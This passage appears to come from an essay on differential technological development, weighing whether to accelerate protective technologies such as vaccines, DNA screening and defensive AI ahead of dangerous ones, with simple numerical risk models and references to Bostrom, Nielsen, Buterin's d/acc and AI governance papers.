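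Betz's outline of *Superintelligence* includes a different argument for an early start. Society may not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early has weaker tools, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare. This favors starting early and then moving slowly. The argument has little force now that several large companies have been working on advanced AI for years.

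### Knowledge with two uses

Much of the knowledge that helps people defend against a danger also helps them create it. Greene (2025) describes American policy's category for biology of this kind, "dual use research of concern," which covers research that people could misapply to do serious harm with little or no modification. Work on a vaccine may fall into this category if it shows how a virus could escape the immune system.

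Suppose the engineering tools will arrive in year 10 and the vaccines in year 20, and there is no detection network. A research program brings the vaccines forward by four years. That replaces four years at a 1 percent hazard with four years at 0.2 percent, which lowers X by 0.032. But if the program's published methods also bring the tools forward, each year adds 0.01. The program therefore lowers risk only if

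years by which the tools come forward < f × years by which the vaccines come forward,

where f is the share of the hazard that the vaccines remove. Here f is 0.8, so the limit is 3.2 years. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that advances that help offense and defense equally are neutral for security. In this example, bringing both forward by four years adds 0.008 to X, because the vaccines leave a fifth of the danger in place and people face it for longer.

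Funders can look for protective work that gives little help to attackers. For example, better screening of DNA orders, one of Sandberg's suggestions, makes it harder to buy the parts of a dangerous virus and teaches an attacker little about how to design one. The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers whether people could design technologies that work only when used for defense.

It can be hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but might make a country more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth bombers. Nielsen also thinks some AI safety research has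 plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology improves in small steps, when it spreads slowly, or when the danger follows from what defines the technology, as in an experiment that makes a pathogen more contagious. But Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies is a reason for caution, because it includes surveillance and superintelligence. Many people now see surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and Nielsen suspects that few would count work on superintelligence as protective.

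### Does protection depend on general progress?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives a reason to speed up science as a whole, even when it produces more dangerous inventions than protective ones. In the paper's model, large organizations such as governments use the latest knowledge to protect people, while small groups that might attack use knowledge that is T years old. If knowledge grows at rate g, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)^T, so faster growth raises the ratio.

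If attackers lag defenders by 20 years, defenders know about 1.5 times as much as attackers when knowledge grows at 2 percent a year, and 2.2 times as much at 4 percent. Faster growth still helps if AI gives small groups some of the knowledge they lack. If AI closed half the gap, the ratios would be about 1.2 and 1.4. A general slowdown would weaken protection by letting attackers get closer to the frontier.

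The argument depends on the lag staying fixed. If doubling the growth rate also halved the time that small groups need to catch up, the ratio at 4 percent growth would be about 1.5, the same as at 2 percent. The ratio also leaves out dangers from the large organizations themselves, such as a government's weapons program or an accident at a leading AI company.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this approach in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it *defensive acceleration*, often shortened to "def/acc" or "d/acc." It appeals to people who want fast technological progress but don't trust speed alone to make technology safe. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the order in which new capabilities arrive may matter as much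 as what they are, and that AI progress will not by default neutralize the risks it creates. IFP wants the United States to deliberately speed up both beneficial and defensive uses of AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a pessimistic view of relying on defense in a world with little AI regulation. Defenses would have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might help someone build, and some future weapons may be much easier to use than to stop. With five such weapons and an independent 90 percent chance of an adequate defense against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be about 59 percent.

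Partial defenses work better against accidents than against attackers. If five kinds of laboratory are equally likely to cause a disaster, making four of them safe removes 80 percent of the danger. Blocking four of five weapons may remove much less, because a determined attacker can switch to the fifth.

Defense also has to keep up with each new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important new AI capabilities with the time people need to assess them and respond. Suppose a new capability arrives every three months, and a single team needs six months to respond to each, one at a time. The backlog then grows by two capabilities a year. It would stop growing if the team halved its response time or developers halved the rate of release. The paper cautions that responding more slowly than capabilities arrive doesn't always mean protection is falling behind,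 since existing restrictions may already cover a new capability or developers may hold it back until safeguards are ready.

### What remains of the choice between fast and slow

Speeding up only the protective technologies reduces the need to choose between fast and slow progress, but doesn't remove it. In the biology example, a society that can build both detection and vaccines before the tools arrive has little need to slow the rest of its technology because of those tools. But if researchers need the tools to make the vaccines, the safest possible order is detection, tools, vaccines. That leaves ten years at a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, for a total risk of 5 percent.

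A general slowdown that doubled this gap would raise the risk to about 10 percent. A government could instead speed up the vaccine work and allow only a few secure laboratories to use the tools until it was finished. If those limits removed 80 percent of the hazard, the risk during the ten years would be about 1 percent. Development would continue at full speed, but wider adoption of the tools would have to wait.

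If the protection is a treaty that nobody can speed up, the only way to have it in force first is to delay the dangerous technology.
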